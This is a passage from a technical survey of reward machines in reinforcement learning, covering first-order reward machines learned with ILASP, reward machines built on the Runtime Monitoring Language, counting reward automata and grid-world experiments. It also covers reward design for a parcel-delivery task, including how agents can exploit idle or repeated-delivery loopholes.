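ILASP has to choose a subset of these rules, so even the smaller gap in the first two rows makes a large difference to the search.

The agent starts with a machine that has only an initial state and no edges, and it acts at random. The environment labels each trace by whether it reached the goal. When the agent first reaches the goal, ILASP learns a machine from the traces so far. This machine is often wrong. For example, it may contain just one edge for the goal cell. A counterexample is a successful trace that the current machine does not accept, or an unsuccessful one that it does. Each time the agent finds one, ILASP learns a new machine that fits all the examples. According to a theorem of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, this process finds the target machine after finitely many counterexamples if the hypothesis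 space contains it.

The agent does not know the observables or predicates in advance either, and the learner collects them from the traces. This works for "all yellow" because the environment marks a trace as successful only if it includes every yellow checkpoint, so the list of yellow checkpoints is complete after the first success.

Among the machines that fit, ILASP selects one with as few rules as possible. This favours quantifiers when there are several objects of a colour, but not when there is only one. With a single yellow checkpoint, the formulas yellow(o0), ∃X.yellow(X) and ∀X.yellow(X) all need one rule and fit the same traces, so the traces give no evidence about which will be right when a second yellow checkpoint appears. Parac and colleagues describe a related problem with minimal machines. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, the learner omits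 the coffee from the machine, although the task requires it.

### Where the code and the definition differ

The ASP code makes "all yellow" true only at the first step at which the agent has seen every yellow checkpoint. Under the formal definition, it stays true until the machine empties the buffer. In an example from Ardon and colleagues, the agent satisfies the formula ∀X.yellow(X) ∧ goal by visiting both yellow checkpoints and later reaching the goal. In the code, "all yellow" is false again by the time the agent reaches the goal, so the machine needs an extra state between seeing the last yellow checkpoint and reaching the goal, which the learned machines have.

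The learner must also prevent two transitions out of one state from being possible at once, so it requires some atom to appear positively on one transition and negatively on the other. To compare quantified atoms with ground atoms, it expands the quantified atoms over the list of objects, so ∀X.yellow(X) counts as a positive occurrence of both yellow(o0) and yellow(o1).

This expansion ignores the buffer, so two transitions can pass the test even if their formulas can both be true at the same step. Suppose one requires ∀X.yellow(X) and the other requires yellow(o1) ∧ ¬yellow(o0). They pass because yellow(o0) appears positively in one and negatively in the other. But if the agent visits checkpoint 0 and then checkpoint 1, both formulas are true at the second visit, and the machine takes whichever transition it checks first. None of the machines in the experiments contains such a pair.

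### One agent for each machine state

CRM trains a single policy for the whole machine. Ardon and colleagues instead train a separate agent for each machine state, so that they can later reuse or replace one policy without changing the others. In the checkpoint task, one agent acts while the machine is in u₀, another in u₁, and a third in u₂.

When the team earns a reward r, each of the n′ agents that took part receives r/n′. Here each agent gets 1/3, but only if the whole team succeeds. An agent that finishes its own stage but leaves the next one impossible to complete therefore receives none of the task reward. To speed up learning, Ardon and colleagues add a shaping reward based on the machine's distance from its accepting state.

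The agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. PPO learns only from experience that the current policy generated, so it cannot use CRM's artificial experiences.

The machine state alone is not enough for the agent in u₀. It might be standing on the same cell with the same machine state, having visited either yellow checkpoint, and the right direction depends on which. Ardon and colleagues therefore add one bit for each object in the "all" formula, to show whether the buffer contains it:

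s′ᵤ = s ⊕ [1{p ∈ B} for each p in gᵤ]

Here s is the environment state, ⊕ appends the bits to it, B is the buffer, and gᵤ is the list of ground atoms that the "all" formula requires. If the agent has visited checkpoint 0 but not checkpoint 1, the bits are (1, 0). The agents for u₁ and u₂ don't need these bits because their formulas depend only on the latest observation.

With m yellow checkpoints there are m bits and 2^m combinations, so the agent's state space is as large as before, but the agent learns differently. With ten yellow checkpoints, a propositional machine under this scheme would have 1,023 separate agents just for the yellow stage. The FORM has one agent with ten extra inputs, and its neural network can apply what it learns from one combination to another. A table of values could not do this, because it needs a separate entry for each combination.

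### Three tasks in a grid world

Ardon and colleagues compared five methods: plain PPO, PPO with a recurrent network that can remember past observations, a FORM written by hand, the propositional method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, and their own method. They used twelve random seeds, and ILASP had one hour to find each machine. All the methods with reward machines used one agent per state, so differences between their results reflect the type of machine and whether it had to be learned.

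The table gives the number of states in each machine and the time of the last ILASP run, which found the correct machine:

| Task | FORM states | Propositional states | ILASP time, FORM | ILASP time, propositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllYellow | 3 | 5 | 1.0 s | 16.3 s |
| GreenButOne-NoLava | 4 | 4 | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Blue-AllYellow-7 | 5 | 7 | 12.8 s | timed out |

In AllYellow, the agent must visit both yellow checkpoints and then the goal. Plain PPO failed because it has no memory of earlier visits. Recurrent PPO quickly reached a high return but never found the best policy. Both methods that learn a reward machine found the best policy. The FORM method found it significantly faster than the propositional method, and almost as fast as when the FORM was handwritten. The FORM method had only two policies to train, while the propositional method had four.

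In GreenButOne-NoLava, the agent must visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then reach the goal, without stepping on any of five lava cells. Only two of the three green checkpoints qualify, so the propositional machine needs two edges where the FORM has one, with the formula ∃X.green(X) ∧ ¬green(o12). Both machines have the same number of states, and the two methods performed about equally well, so existential quantification alone brought little benefit at this size. The handwritten FORM converged faster than either method.

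The formula also relies on the agent seeing one checkpoint at a time. If a single observation contained both checkpoint 11 and checkpoint 12, the formula would be false, although 11 is an acceptable choice. The language cannot directly express "some green checkpoint that is not number 12", because X would have to appear in two places.

In Blue-AllYellow-7, the agent must visit any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, checkpoint 7 and the goal, in that order. The FORM method learned the correct machine and performed as well with it as with the handwritten one, while the propositional method never found a correct machine for the task.

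This last result is better evidence about the learning method than about propositional machines. The machine it failed to learn has only seven states and eight transitions. A person could draw it in a few minutes, but the experiments do not include a handwritten propositional version. Timeouts can also depend on how the learner receives its examples. Parac and colleagues later found that the same propositional method timed out on a task it had solved in 2021, even with perfect labels. They attribute this to their own training set-up, which added all the conflicting traces at once.

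Krug and Neider object that the evidence for FORMs comes only from small, discrete environments. The grid also had just two or three objects of each colour during learning, and quantifiers help least when there are so few objects.

### From two yellow checkpoints to six

In the transfer experiments, Ardon and colleagues took the machine and policies they had learned for AllYellow with two yellow checkpoints and reused them in grids with four and six. The machine needed no change, because ∀X.yellow(X) contains no checkpoint numbers. A propositional machine for this task would have needed 5 states for two checkpoints, 17 for four and 65 for six.

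They retrained only the policy for u₀, where the agent collects the yellow checkpoints, and initialized it with the old policy. They kept the policy for u₁, where the agent walks to the goal. In both grids, learning was much faster than from scratch.

This version requires someone to know which policies need retraining. When Ardon and colleagues retrained all of them instead, they still got a decent speed-up with four yellow checkpoints, but only a marginal one with six. A single policy for the whole machine failed in the new grids. Most of the gain therefore depends on retraining only the policies that need it.

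The new grids were also known before retraining began. The agent in u₀ had 4 combinations of bits in the original grid, 16 with four yellow checkpoints and 64 with six, and it had to be retrained for each new grid. So the task description carries over to a different number of objects, but the agent has to relearn its behaviour where a condition uses "all".

### The delivery task

A natural attempt at the delivery task has one transition from "empty" to "carrying" on ∃X.pick(X) and another back to "empty" on ∃X.deliver(X). The X in each condition is independent of the other, so on pick(a) deliver(b), the machine returns to "empty" as if the agent had delivered a.

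No other arrangement of quantified atoms solves this. Compare two traces:

- pick(a) deliver(a)
- pick(a) deliver(b)

At the second step, ∃X.deliver(X) is true in both traces, while ∀X.pick(X) and ∀X.deliver(X) are false in both because the agent has picked up only one object and delivered only one. Every quantified atom has the same value in both traces, so any machine built from these atoms gives both the same verdict, however many states it has. Adding ground atoms helps only for the objects they name, so the argument still applies if the machine names neither a nor b. A FORM therefore cannot handle even the variant with a carrying capacity of one, which a register automaton handles with a single register.

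The programmer can name every object with ground atoms, but then the machine grows with the list of objects. "All" is useful for a different requirement, that the agent deliver every object on the list, including those it has never touched. Even then, after pick(a) deliver(a) pick(a), the buffer still contains deliver(a), so the machine treats a as delivered while the agent is holding it. The buffer can only gain atoms until the next transition, whereas the pending set must also lose them.

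If the environment keeps an inventory, there is a short solution. Suppose the labelling function reads the inventory and returns pending(x) at every step for each object that is still pending. The machine then needs two transitions:

- to u_A on end ∧ ¬∃X.pending(X);
- to u_R on end ∧ ∃X.pending(X).

This works because "some" is evaluated only on the present step. It would fail if the labelling function instead returned settled(x) for each object that is not pending. The buffer would keep settled(a) from before the pickup, so ∀X.settled(X) could be true while a is pending. In the working design, the environment stores all the memory, as with the arrays in LTLfMT.

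### A new object in mid-episode

Suppose the machine for the checkpoint task is running with yellow checkpoints 0 and 1 when a third, o20, appears. By definition, the labelling function returns a subset of the Herbrand base. If o20 is not among the constants, the Herbrand base does not contain yellow(o20), so the labelling function's output cannot include it.

A programmer could let the list of constants grow during the episode. What happens then depends on when o20 joins the list:

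| When o20 joins the list | Effect on "all yellow" | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| While the machine is in u₀ | now requires three visits | its input grows from two bits to three |
| After the machine has left u₀ | none | it can earn the reward without visiting o20 |
| Only when the agent steps on it | requires two visits until then | it can leave u₀ without ever learning of o20 |

The first row gives the right requirement, but an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs. Adding spare inputs for future checkpoints would solve the immediate problem, but would set a new upper limit on the number of checkpoints. The last row resembles quantified event automata, whose quantifiers also exclude objects that have not appeared in any event.

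The quantifier "some" handles new objects much better. If a new blue checkpoint appears and the labelling function can report it, the machine can move from u₁ to u₂ as soon as the agent steps on that checkpoint. This transition doesn't depend on how many other blue checkpoints exist, and the agent needs no extra bit.

FORMs thus suit tasks with a finite list of objects that is complete before the agent needs it. Unlike with an ordinary reward machine, the list can differ between environments, but it cannot safely change while an "all" condition is in use.

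### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

In later work, Krug and Neider point out that a FORM needs a labelling function and cannot infer numerical ranges. If a condition depends on whether x lies between two values, someone has to choose the values and supply an atom for that range. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines can infer such limits, but they have no quantifiers over objects.

Levina and colleagues propose another short way to express "all". Their numeric reward machines store the number of boxes the agent has not yet collected. This count is enough if every box disappears when the agent collects it, but the count needs a fixed upper bound. Guiding the agent through the subtasks also requires unfolding the machine into an ordinary one.

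Noise is also a problem for a method that must fit every example. If the detector missed one yellow checkpoint, a successful trace would look like evidence against "all yellow". In experiments by Parac and colleagues, the propositional method that FORM learning builds on did well on most tasks with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones. Their own method, Prob-IRM, lets ILASP ignore unlikely examples for a penalty. It still learns propositional machines, and they name first-order ones as a direction for future work.

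Parac, Ardon and colleagues also return to propositional machines in *RM-VLM*. One of their tasks is to visit six objects: two red, then two blue, then two green. Not counting a rejecting state, a propositional machine needs ten states for this, and a FORM would need four. The extra states may not matter much when a program writes the machine. Across twelve tasks, a language model produced a correct propositional machine from an English description in 114 of 120 runs. This weakens the case for using quantifiers to save effort, at least with six objects, but a propositional machine still doesn't cover objects that are missing from its list. Parac, Ardon and colleagues plan to extend their method to hierarchies of reward machines.

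None of these extensions lets a FORM carry an object from one transition to the next. Doing so would require a formula with a variable that keeps its value between events, as in the reward machines of Donnelly and colleagues.

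## Reward machines built on the Runtime Monitoring Language

In the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), a variable can take its value from one event and keep it for later ones. *RML* (Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues, 2021) defines the meaning of a specification by translating it into a small calculus, which the RML compiler also uses. Donnelly and colleagues turned monitors written in RML into reward machines.

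### Event types and terms

An RML event is a set of key-value pairs. If a robot moves three cells north, the event might be `{action: "move", direction: "north", distance: 3}`. An event type gives a name to a pattern:

`move(x, y) matches {action: "move", direction: x, distance: y}`

The event above matches this type with x = "north" and y = 3. It would still match if it contained other pairs, such as the time of day.

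Reward machines built on the Runtime Monitoring Language match events against event types instead of using a labelling function's list of propositions. A single event type covers every direction and distance, so the programmer does not have to list these values. The environment still has to supply them in the right format.

A term describes which sequences of events are acceptable. Terms combine as follows:

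- `t1 t2` accepts a sequence for t1 followed by one for t2.
- `t1 | t2`, the shuffle, accepts any interleaving of a sequence for t1 with one for t2, as long as each keeps its own order.
- `t1 ∨ t2` accepts what either term accepts, and `t1 ∧ t2` accepts only what both accept.
- `t*` accepts any number of repetitions of t, including none, and `t?` makes t optional.
- `if (condition) t1 else t2` selects a term according to stored values.
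- `{let x; t}` declares a variable x for use inside t. The first event that matches a pattern containing x fixes its value.

Donnelly and colleagues use the event type above in a rule that the agent must undo a move:

`{let x, y; move(x, y) if (x = "north") move("south", y) else move("north", y)}`

After a move of three cells north, the only acceptable next event is a move of three cells south. An ordinary reward machine would need a separate state for each combination of direction and distance.

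### How events rewrite the term

The monitor's memory is the term itself. Each event replaces the current term with a new one that describes what may still follow. Donnelly and colleagues illustrate this with a term in which the number carried by b decides whether c or d must come next:

`a {let n; b(n) if (n > 2) c else d}`

| Event | Term afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| a | `{let n; b(n) if (n > 2) c else d}` | Currently False |
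| b(3) | `c` | Currently False |
| c | the empty term | Currently True |

If the second event were b(2), the term would become `d` instead. The number 3 does not appear in the new term, because the rest of the task depends only on whether it exceeds 2.

RML has four verdicts, which depend on the trace so far and on its possible continuations:

| Verdict | Is the trace so far acceptable? | Continuations |
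|---|---|---|
| True | yes | all are acceptable |
| Currently True | yes | at least one is unacceptable |
| Currently False | no | at least one is acceptable |
| False | no | none is acceptable |

The verdict after c is only "Currently True" because any further event would make the trace unacceptable. If d arrived after b(3), the monitor could not rewrite the term, and the verdict would be "False".

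Rewriting is deterministic. If both sides of a shuffle or a union could accept an event, the left side takes it. The monitor therefore keeps one current term and never backtracks. According to Ancona and colleagues, this determinism and the simplification of terms during a run make the monitors significantly faster.

A term can also carry numbers that the monitor computes. In the next example, from Donnelly and colleagues, the definitions have a parameter n in angle brackets, and the specification accepts any number of As followed by equally many Bs:

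```
Main = A<1>
A<n> = a (A<n+1> ∨ B<n-1>)
B<n> = if (n > 0) b B<n-1> else b
```

On the trace A A B B, the term `A<1>` becomes `A<2> ∨ B<0>`, then `A<3> ∨ B<1>`, then `B<0>`, and finally the empty term. An ordinary reward machine can check that the As are followed by equally many Bs only up to a fixed number of As.

### The delivery task as a recursive term

The following specification of the delivery task illustrates the language. It was not an experiment: Donnelly and colleagues did not train an agent on it. It adapts a common RML pattern for programs that must release every resource they acquire:

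`Main = {let x; pick(x) (deliver(x) | Main)}?`

After an object's pickup, the monitor expects its delivery, shuffled with a new copy of `Main` that allows further pickups. On the trace pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a) deliver(b), the published rewriting rules give these steps:

1. The event pick(a) sets x to a, and the term becomes `deliver(a) | Main`. The new copy of `Main` has its own "let", so its x has no value yet.
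2. The event pick(b) does not match `deliver(a)`, so the copy of `Main` takes it. The term becomes `deliver(a) | (deliver(b) | Main)`.
3. The event deliver(a) matches the left side and leaves the empty term there. The monitor removes the empty term, which leaves `deliver(b) | Main`.
4. The event deliver(b) leaves `Main`.

The verdict is "Currently False" after each of the first three events and "Currently True" after the last. A shuffle can end only when both of its sides can end, and `deliver(b)` cannot end until b arrives.

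If "let" were outside the recursion, the first pickup would fix x for the whole episode, and the agent could never pick up a different object.

Removing the shuffle gives a rule for an agent that must deliver each object before picking up another:

`Main = {let x; pick(x) deliver(x) Main}?`

Trace slicing cannot express this ban with the same events, but the RML monitor can check it because the monitor applies a single term to the whole trace.

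### Repeated pickups, stray deliveries and the end of the episode

The recursive term is stricter than the delivery task. In the task, a second pickup of a pending object has no effect, but the term requires two deliveries of a after pick(a) pick(a). Delivering an object that is not pending also has no effect in the task, but under the term it produces the verdict "False".

The reward design of Donnelly and colleagues causes another problem. They treat "Currently True" as success and end the task there, so the agent would succeed the first time a delivery left no object pending. It could pick up one object, deliver it and collect the full reward. This version solves all three problems:

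```
anyDeliver matches deliver(_)
Main = Deliveries end
Deliveries = anyDeliver* {let x; pick(x) (pick(x)* deliver(x) | Deliveries)}?
```

Here `pick(x)*` matches repeated pickups of a pending object, and `anyDeliver*` matches stray deliveries. The verdict stays "Currently False" until "end" arrives. The monitor accepts "end" only if `Deliveries` can stop at that point, which requires no object to be pending. Otherwise the verdict is "False".

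This specification relies on the rule that the left side of a shuffle takes an event first. When `deliver(a)` occurs, the part of the term that requires it takes the event before `anyDeliver*` can. If the two sides were swapped, `anyDeliver*` would absorb every delivery, and the agent could never complete the task after a pickup.

No object appears by name, so the monitor can process pick(4711) without any preparation. After its delivery, an object disappears from the term, which therefore records only pending objects. This makes a delivered object locally fresh again. To ban a second pickup for the rest of the episode, the programmer can add a condition to the original version:

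`Main = {let x; pick(x) ((deliver(x) | Main) ∧ notPick(x)*)}?`

The event type `notPick(x)` matches every event except a pickup of x. The term keeps one such condition for each object the agent has handled.

### The current term in the agent's state

Donnelly and colleagues write W for the set of all terms that the monitor can reach from the initial one. The agent observes a pair (s, t) from S × W, where s is the environment state and t is the current term. This is the usual product state, with a term in place of the machine's state. At each step, the system

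1. finds the event types that match the event;
2. rewrites the term and computes the verdict;
3. calculates the reward from the verdict, the new term and the environment state;
4. gives the agent the reward and the new pair.

In the main experiment, the reward is 100 for "Currently True", 0 for "Currently False" and −40 for "False". The agent also receives 10 whenever the term changes and 2 the first time it reaches each pair of environment state and term.

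The bonus for changing the term works in their experiments because each change brings the agent closer to the end of the task. It would be a mistake in the delivery task, where picking up a parcel changes the term and delivering it changes the term back, so the agent would earn 20 for each round trip. Without discounting, five round trips with the same parcel would earn as much as completing the task.

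### Why the set of terms can be infinite

W can be infinite even when the environment has finitely many states, because a term can contain any number or identity. Donnelly and colleagues point out that standard tabular algorithms then have no guarantee of convergence. The guarantee requires the agent to keep revisiting every row of the table, which is impossible when the table is infinite.

In the delivery task, an agent that has learned what to do in `deliver(4710) | Main` has no estimates when it first encounters parcel 4711, because `deliver(4711) | Main` is a different row of the table.

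Even with a fixed list of objects, there are more terms than pending sets, because a term also records the order of the pickups. The terms `deliver(a) | (deliver(b) | Main)` and `deliver(b) | (deliver(a) | Main)` accept the same continuations, but a table stores them as different states. Two objects give five terms instead of four pending sets, and ten objects give 9,864,101 terms instead of 1,024 sets. An encoding that ignores the order would remove these duplicates.

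Limiting the length of an episode does not make W finite either. An agent with 100 steps can have at most 100 pending objects, but these could be any of infinitely many. A limit does work for counting reward automata, which *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) introduced as finite machines with counters. If an episode lasts at most H steps and no transition adds more than m to a counter, no counter can exceed H × m, so the machine has finitely many configurations.

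Donnelly and colleagues suggest converting the term into a vector. One option is to give each possible memory value its own position and put a 1 there when the value is active. This keeps the state space finite but may lose information that the task requires. For numbers, the vector can instead contain the value itself, which suits neural networks better but leaves infinitely many states. The second option fits object identities poorly, since parcels with adjacent numbers, such as 4711 and 4712, need not have anything in common. Donnelly and colleagues' experiments used tasks with finitely many terms and ordinary tables.

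### Counting with numbers that nobody listed

The experiments take place in LetterEnv, a grid world with letters on some squares, which Bester and colleagues also used. In one of their tasks, the agent can observe the letter A a random number of times, N, before B replaces it. The agent must then observe B once and C exactly N times. Their automaton needs a single counter. Each A adds 1, B moves the machine to its next state, and each C subtracts 1. The agent receives its reward when the counter reaches zero.

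Donnelly and colleagues changed the environment so that the agent observes A only once and receives the number N with it. The agent must then observe B, C and N copies of D, a sequence they write as A(N)BCD^N. Any letter out of order means failure. Leaving out the parts that skip blank squares, the RML specification is

```
Main = {let n; a(n) b c D<n>}
D<n> = if (n > 0) d D<n-1> else all
```

where `all` accepts anything that follows. The same two lines work for every N. Donnelly and colleagues tested values from 1 to 10, with 20 runs for each value and method.

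They compared RML reward machines with counting reward automata trained in two ways, with ordinary Q-learning and with a counterfactual version that, like CRM, learns about several machine configurations from one real step:

| Method | N from 1 to 3 | N from 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting automaton, counterfactual Q-learning | learned fastest | failed |
| RML reward machine, Q-learning | learned second fastest | learned |
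| Counting automaton, Q-learning | learned slowest | failed |

The failures occur because Donnelly and colleagues gave the automaton propositions for only the numbers 1 to 3, a limit they describe as arbitrary. A counting reward automaton reads propositions, so it can receive a number only through a proposition such as A(3), whose transition adds 3 to the counter. Seven more propositions would have covered the whole experiment, but no finite list can cover every number.

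Counters give a machine more memory but do not extend its list of possible inputs. The variable in the RML event type removes the need for that list.

The difference in speed between RML and ordinary Q-learning on the counting automaton is weaker evidence because the two methods had different rewards. The automaton gave a reward of 1 for each advance and −1 for failure, without the large final reward that the RML machine gave. The advantage of counterfactual learning is easier to interpret because the two methods it was compared with learned from only one machine configuration per step. Donnelly and colleagues leave counterfactual learning for RML to future work.

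The paper says it uses counting reward automata for the comparison because no other approach based on reward machines uses memory. But it also cites pushdown reward machines, which have a stack, and numeric reward machines, which add numerical quantities. Its experiments include neither.

### Hiding the monitor's state from the agent

RMLGym, an earlier framework (2023), also calculates rewards with an RML monitor, but it passes only the verdict back to the learning system, so the agent cannot observe the monitor's current term. When the agent stands next to the letter C, for example, moving there is correct if it has already observed A and B, and a failure otherwise.

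Donnelly and colleagues tested the effect on the same task with N fixed at 1. They trained three methods for 1,000 episodes and measured the share of successes over the latest 50:

- The RML reward machine learned the task.
- A version without the bonus for changing the term also learned it, and reached constant success slightly earlier. Donnelly and colleagues suspect that random exploratory actions explain the difference.
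- RMLGym did not learn the task reliably.

The result agrees with the theory, but the exploration settings may exaggerate the gap. RMLGym started with 75% random actions and repeatedly multiplied this share by 0.999. If it did so once per episode, about 28% of its actions were still random at the end. The RML reward machine started at 40% and used a factor of 0.99, which would leave almost none. One wrong letter ends the task, so random actions alone would have caused many of RMLGym's failures. However, Donnelly and colleagues chose RMLGym's settings as the best from a systematic search.

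### A task that depends on a threshold

The last comparison is about specification length and involves no training. In the task, the agent observes A some number of times N, then B. It must then observe C if N is below a fixed threshold M, and D otherwise.

Donnelly and colleagues count branches, by which they mean states or counters that stand for different values of N. An ordinary reward machine needs M of them, because it has to count up to the threshold with its states. The RML specification stores N in one parameter and compares it with M in one "if", so its size stays constant as M grows. (The formula printed in the paper has C and D the wrong way round, which does not affect its length.)

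They also conclude that a counting reward automaton needs M branches, because it can test only whether a counter is zero. This seems too pessimistic. Bester and colleagues allow a transition to add any whole number to a counter, so one counter is enough:

1. The first A adds M − 1.
2. Each later A subtracts 1, unless the counter is already zero.
3. After B, the machine requires C if the counter is above zero and D if it is zero.

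With M = 3, two As leave the counter at 1, so C must follow. Four As take it through 2, 1, 0 and 0, so D must follow. A larger threshold changes only the number in the first step. RML specifications are therefore clearly shorter than ordinary reward machines for this task, but not clearly shorter than counting reward automata.

### What RML can express

RML includes all the operators of regular expressions, so it can describe any task that an ordinary reward machine can. The counting examples show that it can also describe tasks that an ordinary reward machine can't. Donnelly and colleagues add that, over finite traces, RML is more expressive than linear temporal logic with three verdicts. They leave open its exact expressive power, including which questions about a specification an algorithm can decide.

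One part of the answer follows from the definitions with parameters. They can imitate a machine with two counters, using one definition for each line of its program:

```
Line3<x, y> = step Line4<x+1, y>
Line5<x, y> = if (x > 0) step Line6<x-1, y> else step Line7<x, y>
Halt<x, y> = empty
```

`Line3` adds 1 to the first counter, and `Line5` subtracts 1 from it if it is not zero. Therefore, as with LTLfMT, no algorithm can decide for every RML specification whether an agent could ever satisfy it. The monitor can still check any particular trace. The argument relies on arithmetic, which the delivery task's specification does not use.

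The experiments provide no direct evidence about tasks with arbitrary objects. Their data were numbers rather than object identities, and the monitor never had to store more than one value at a time. None of the specifications uses the shuffle operator, which the delivery task needs to follow several objects at once. In Donnelly and colleagues' prototype, communication between the monitor and the environment also slows each step, although they expect optimisation could remove much of this delay.

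## Turning per-object verdicts into a reward and an observation

An RML monitor gives one verdict on the whole trace, but a sliced monitor gives a separate verdict for each object. A learning algorithm needs a single reward at every step and an observable state. The designer must therefore choose how to combine the verdicts and how much of the monitor's memory the agent should see.

### Three ways to combine the verdicts

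At the event "end", each parcel's copy of the machine D moves from "idle" to "done" or from "pending" to "failed". Three simple rewards are:

- **Pay per object:** 1 whenever a parcel's monitor moves from "pending" to "idle".
- **Pay for completion:** 1 at "end" if no monitor moves to "failed", and 0 otherwise.
- **Penalise violations:** −1 at "end" for each monitor that moves to "failed".

These are illustrations, not designs from a published experiment. On a trace with three parcels, they give:

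| Event | Pending afterwards | Per object | Completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick(a) | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pick(b) | a, b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| deliver(a) | b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| pick(c) | b, c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| deliver(c) | b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| end | b | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If the agent had also delivered b before the end, the totals would be 3, 1 and 0.

The per-object reward has to depend on the move from "pending" to "idle", not on the verdict "satisfied", because every parcel the agent has never touched also counts as satisfied, and there may be infinitely many. Counting only parcels in the monitor's table would not be enough, because a stray deliver(e) creates a satisfied entry for e without any work.

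Rewarding the agent only for completing the whole task gives it little to learn from. An untrained agent that picks up ten parcels and delivers each independently with probability 1/2 would earn that reward in only one episode in 1,024, whereas the per-object reward would give it five on average.

Graded verdicts are another way to give more feedback. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) lets a formula have any value from 0 to 1 and defines the value of "φ and ψ" as the smaller of their two values. If every value is 0 or 1, this is the same as rewarding only completion of the whole task. With graded values, the reward depends only on the object with the lowest value. If three parcels have values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, progress on the first or third does not change the reward.

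In their experiments, graded monitors helped most in control problems. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, average task completion was 95% with the graded monitor and 5% with the true-or-false one. On Frozen Lake, a small grid world, the true-or-false monitor did slightly better, averaging 62% to the graded monitor's 59%. None of these tests involved a varying set of objects.

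Adalat and Belardinelli also let safety rules override other rewards. Once the agent breaks such a rule, it receives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode. If the warehouse had such a rule against dropping parcels, the agent could not make up for a dropped parcel with extra deliveries. But after one drop, it would also have no reason to deliver the parcels it still holds.

### An agent that picks up nothing

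An agent that never picks up a parcel satisfies the delivery task vacuously, because it never takes on an obligation. It earns 0 under the per-object reward but the maximum under the other two, which is 1 for completion and 0 for violations.

Idleness can even be the only optimal behaviour. Suppose the agent delivers each parcel it picks up with probability 0.95. If it picks up three, its expected completion reward is 0.95³, or about 0.86, while an idle agent gets 1 for certain.

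*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives a trained agent a vacuity score, which is the share of its successful episodes that would still satisfy the formula if the required response were impossible. In the delivery task, making deliveries impossible turns the requirement into "never pick anything up", so the score is the share of successful episodes without a pickup. If an agent succeeds in 80 episodes and picks up nothing in 60 of them, its score is 0.75.

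One of Bacchiani's tests used a version of Frozen Lake in which the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a "reset" cell if it enters an "act" cell. Two equally short routes reach the goal, one through both cells and one that avoids "act". Bacchiani trained 50 agents with a reward for satisfying the formula, and compared each with other trained agents that had similar success rates and returns. In 44 of the 50 runs, the agent's vacuity score was higher than the comparison agents' average, and the mean difference over all 50 runs was 0.237.

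Extra rewards for getting closer to satisfying the formula had the opposite effect, with a mean difference of −0.165. But Bacchiani proves that this form of shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. An idle policy that is optimal without shaping therefore remains optimal with it, although shaping may affect which of several equally good policies an agent learns.

In a version of the Taxi grid world, a maintenance warning required the agent to return to a particular location. Every trained agent avoided the warning, including those that learned only from the ordinary task reward. Bacchiani recommends adding test scenarios that force the trigger to occur. In the warehouse, some episodes could start with the robot already holding a parcel. These episodes would show whether the agent can deliver, but they would not give it a reason to pick up parcels in other episodes.

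A stronger repair is to make pickups part of the task by adding the condition ◇pick, so that an idle agent fails. Bacchiani's experiments offer some support, since all 50 agents learned to enter the "act" cell when the formula required it. But a delivery agent could satisfy the condition with one easy parcel and then stop. A quota of five pickups would require more work, but the task would be impossible in an episode with only four parcels, and the agent would gain nothing from picking up a sixth.

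The reward could be a ratio used in research on business processes. In *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti (2015) define the fulfilment ratio as the share of obligations that a process fulfils, or 0 if no obligation arises. If each pickup counts as an obligation, the example trace scores 2/3 and an idle agent scores 0. However, one successful delivery scores the same as ten. The agent can also dilute the loss of b by making seven more round trips with a, which raises the ratio from 2/3 to 9/10.

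The designer could instead start the obligation when a parcel appears, before the agent can choose to avoid it. The environment would emit stock(x) for every parcel, and D would move to "pending" on that event. An idle agent would then fail whenever the warehouse contained a parcel. But this changes the task from delivering what the agent picks up to delivering everything in stock, which may not be possible in the time available.

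### An agent that delivers the same parcel again

Rewarding each object separately avoids the reward for idleness, but it encourages the agent to repeat easy deliveries. After pick(a) deliver(a), the monitor for a is back in "idle", and another pick(a) deliver(a) earns another point. If fetching a new parcel takes 20 steps, while picking up and redelivering one at the station takes two, then in 100 steps an agent that always fetches new parcels earns 5 points and an agent that keeps redelivering one parcel earns about 50.

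The specification has to state whether a repeated success counts, because in some tasks the designer wants repetition. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) includes a task called Loop, in which the agent repeatedly visits a red, a green and a blue triangle and earns a reward for each full round. The paper's agent averaged 5.36 rounds per episode.

One fix is to reward only the first delivery of each parcel. The monitor then needs three states, "untouched", "pending" and "delivered". If it never leaves "delivered", it can't detect that the agent has picked a parcel up again and failed to return it. Detecting this requires a fourth state, "pending again".

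The main drawback is that the monitor needs more memory, because it can no longer stop tracking a parcel after delivery. The agent also has to observe which parcels have already produced a reward. Neither problem arises if the environment can permanently remove a delivered parcel, for example by sending it down a chute.

Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, use a one-time payment of this kind to train robots to arrange cubes. Their reward has three parts:

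- at every step, a small amount proportional to the fraction of cubes currently in place;
- a bonus when all the cubes are in place;
- a bonus the first time each cube reaches its place.

An agent that moves a cube away and back does not earn the first-time bonus again, and it loses some of the per-step reward while the cube is out of place.

Potential-based shaping also makes loops unprofitable. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ assigns a number to every product state. Let Φ be minus the number of pending parcels and γ = 0.9. Starting with nothing pending, the shaping term is −0.9 for a pickup and 1 for the delivery one step later. Their total, discounted to the time of the pickup, is −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

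A genuine delivery also earns zero net shaping reward, so this shaping can only guide the agent towards some other reward. That guidance can still be essential. On a task where a simulated robot must lift and hold a red box, Li and colleagues' agent earned an average return of 1,538 with their form of potential-based shaping and 0 without it.

### New identities for old parcels

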